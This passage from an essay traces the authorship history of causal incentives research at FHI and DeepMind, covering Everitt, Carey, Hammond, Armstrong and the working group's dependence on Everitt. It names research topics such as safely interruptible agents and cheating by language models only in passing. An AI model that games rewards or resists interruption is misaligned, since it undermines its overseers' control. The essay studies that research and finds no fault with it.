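The timing is the biggest problem for the claim. By April 2024, Hammond was the only main author known to be at FHI, so there was hardly any causal incentive research left there for joint authorship to save. Carey's departure in July 2022 is a better test, because it removed a founder of the group from the institute. The research continued without difficulty, but Carey stayed at Oxford and kept a grant. Neither event shows what would have happened if a university author had lost their post, income and supervisor at once.

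The count also includes two papers that continued the work with no DeepMind author, one by Carey, Lee and Evans and one by Jørgensen and colleagues, so a salaried co-author at a company cannot directly explain them. Joint work may still have helped over time, since Carey and Hammond both developed their ideas with Everitt before writing papers without him. The count cannot establish this because it includes later papers only if they have an author from a short list of people who had already worked on the theory.

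### Armstrong's joint papers

Stuart Armstrong of FHI also wrote with DeepMind researchers. He published *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Laurent Orseau in 2016 and a paper on riggable learning with Orseau, Legg and Jan Leike in 2020. These papers shared several advantages with Carey's, including publication and co-authors employed by the company.

The partnership seems to have ended there. No later paper by Armstrong with a DeepMind author is known, though one may exist. Armstrong continued to work on a related problem with different people. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) cites a 2022 preprint on preference change in which Armstrong, Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and Rebecca Gorman call for research across several disciplines.

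DeepMind researchers kept using Armstrong's ideas after they stopped publishing with him. Langlois and Everitt extended the work on interruption in 2021, and path-specific objectives include his counterfactual reward functions as a special case. Armstrong's 2020 paper was already close to the causal research, and Everitt and colleagues list it among the studies that had benefited from their causal diagrams.

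Orseau was still at DeepMind in 2026, so having a salaried co-author was not enough for Armstrong to keep publishing joint papers. Everitt, by contrast, had made causal incentives a main subject of his own research and had founded a group with Carey to pursue it. Orseau and Armstrong had no comparable group. A lasting research programme may matter more than a shared paper, but this comparison covers only two cases, and Armstrong may have moved on because he preferred to start a company.

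### What the research gained and lost at DeepMind

The papers' subjects have changed as DeepMind's share of the authorship has grown. The early papers analysed incentives in general and applied the analysis to grade prediction, recommender systems and fairness. Since the closure, DeepMind researchers have written three papers without university co-authors, on cheating by language models, the world models of general agents, and how far an observer can predict an agent. Research on all three subjects is useful to a company that builds general-purpose AI.

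DeepMind alone does not explain this. Its researchers were writing about the safety of artificial general intelligence in 2019, and two of them co-wrote the last fairness paper in the count, published in 2022 while Carey was still at FHI. Language models have also drawn in researchers across the field, at universities as well as companies.

Some changes of direction came from the results. Everitt (2025) pointed out in a June post that agents need less causal knowledge for new tasks than for new environments. A company that wanted its researchers to promote causal methods would be unlikely to choose that finding. Everitt and Richens then returned to causal influence diagrams for the 2026 paper on latent knowledge.

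The search for a complete test of value of information is a clearer loss. Carey worked on it with van Merwijk and Everitt, and then with Lee and Evans. Nobody in the count has published on it since Carey left university research. The problem is hard and has few immediate uses, so a doctoral student in statistics had more reason to spend years on it than a company researcher does.

### Dependence on Everitt

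Everitt co-wrote all eleven papers in the first period, seven of the nine in the second and four of the seven in the third. By that measure, the research depends on him less now than when FHI was most active. MONA and the paper on collective agency show that people who have worked with the theory can apply it without him.

The working group depends more on Everitt. It had two founders at two institutions, and one has left university research. Its web page lists "Tom" as the contact for joining the meetings, and Everitt's online profile from November 2025 describes him as leading the group.

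Richens is the most obvious person to continue the work if Everitt stopped. He has co-written three of the seven papers since FHI closed, but all three were with Everitt. Both men have worked for DeepMind, so a change of priorities there could affect them both, whereas a decision at FHI could not have stopped Everitt.

It is unclear whether the group still meets. The newest papers on its list in April 2025 were from 2024, and a copy of the page from March 2026 still lists the same paper first. This is weak evidence that the group has stopped, because Everitt's profile links to a separate website for the group, and researchers often neglect such pages while still working. The paper on latent knowledge shows that Everitt, Richens and Francis Ward, who had all written for the group, were still collaborating in June 2026, but that could equally have been a project among three colleagues with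 no regular meetings.
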